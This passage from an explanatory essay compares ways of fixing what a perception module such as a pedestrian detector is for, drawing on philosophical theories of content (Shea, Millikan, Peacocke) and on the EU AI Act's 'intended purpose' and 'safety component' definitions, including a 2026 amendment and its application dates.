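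Dretske thought that content explains behaviour in a similar way. On his account, as Shea describes it, learning connects an internal state to a behaviour because the state carried information about something, and this past fact helps explain why the state causes the behaviour now. But the investigator could use the records without believing that the detector's outputs mean anything, because she needs only the history of selection and not a theory that derives content from it.

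### When the requirement and the function disagree

A module can also fail its requirement while doing what people kept it for. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a creature that represents a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away, and benefits because it runs away faster. Shea replies that if only this running fixes the state's content, and running at that speed is the best response to a predator at 30 feet, then the state means that the predator is 30 feet away.

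Suppose a detector's software similarly subtracts 5 metres from every distance, and the engineers keep the subtraction because the planner then brakes in good time. Every reported position breaks the half-metre requirement. But on both Shea's and Millikan's theories, the message "20" would mean that a person is 25 metres ahead, which is true. If a screen also shows the positions to passengers, that second use might give the same message a second content, which could be false.

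In this case the requirement is more useful than the theory. Another manufacturer that bought the detector would connect it to a different planner, and would want to know that the distances it reported were 5 metres too short. Telling the buyer that those distances were true for the original planner wouldn't help.

### How EU law fixes a purpose

Legislators also define a system's function by what is written in documents. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, relies on a system's "intended purpose". *Article 3*, as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines this as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. The provider, roughly the company that puts the system on the market, specifies this use in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

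An intended purpose is close to a design function, but it doesn't depend on what the designers privately had in mind. In the earlier example, a rural taxi company came to rely on its cars stopping for sheep. If the manufacturer's brochure promised that the cars would stop for sheep, this would be part of the intended purpose even if no designer had thought about sheep. If only the drivers relied on it, it would fall outside the intended purpose, though it might count as "reasonably foreseeable misuse", the Act's term for use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour.

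| | What fixes it | Is missing a sheep a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirement | The wording of the specification | Not if it mentions only people |
| Intended purpose | The provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation | Only if these cover sheep |
| Design function | What the designers meant the detector to do | Not if they had only people in mind |
| Selected function | What earlier versions did that explains why people kept them | Yes, if the manufacturer kept this version because it stopped for sheep |

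An amendment in 2026 made the provider's purpose more important. The Act has special rules for some "safety components", and under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems that the provider intends solely for convenience or for assisting the user don't have a safety function. So two detectors with identical weights could differ in legal function if one company sells its detector for automatic braking and another sells it for counting visitors to a park. As with content, nobody could discover this difference by examining the weights, but here a verifier can look up the provider's intended purpose.

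But the provider's description isn't always decisive, because the definition of a safety component also covers any component whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. This part of the definition depends on what would happen if the component failed, not on what anyone intended or why earlier versions survived.

Whether a perception system must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems depends on the product. The requirements largely don't apply to cars, because the Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle-approval laws. It amends those laws so that future vehicle rules take its requirements into account. A camera that stops a lift's doors from closing on someone would probably be covered directly, as a safety component of a regulated product. A roadside detector that controls the signals at a crossing might also be covered, because the Act lists safety components used in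 managing road traffic.

The Act's definitions have applied since 2 February 2025, the date that KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024) gives for its general provisions. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for components of regulated products. The roadside detector falls under the first date and the lift camera under the second.
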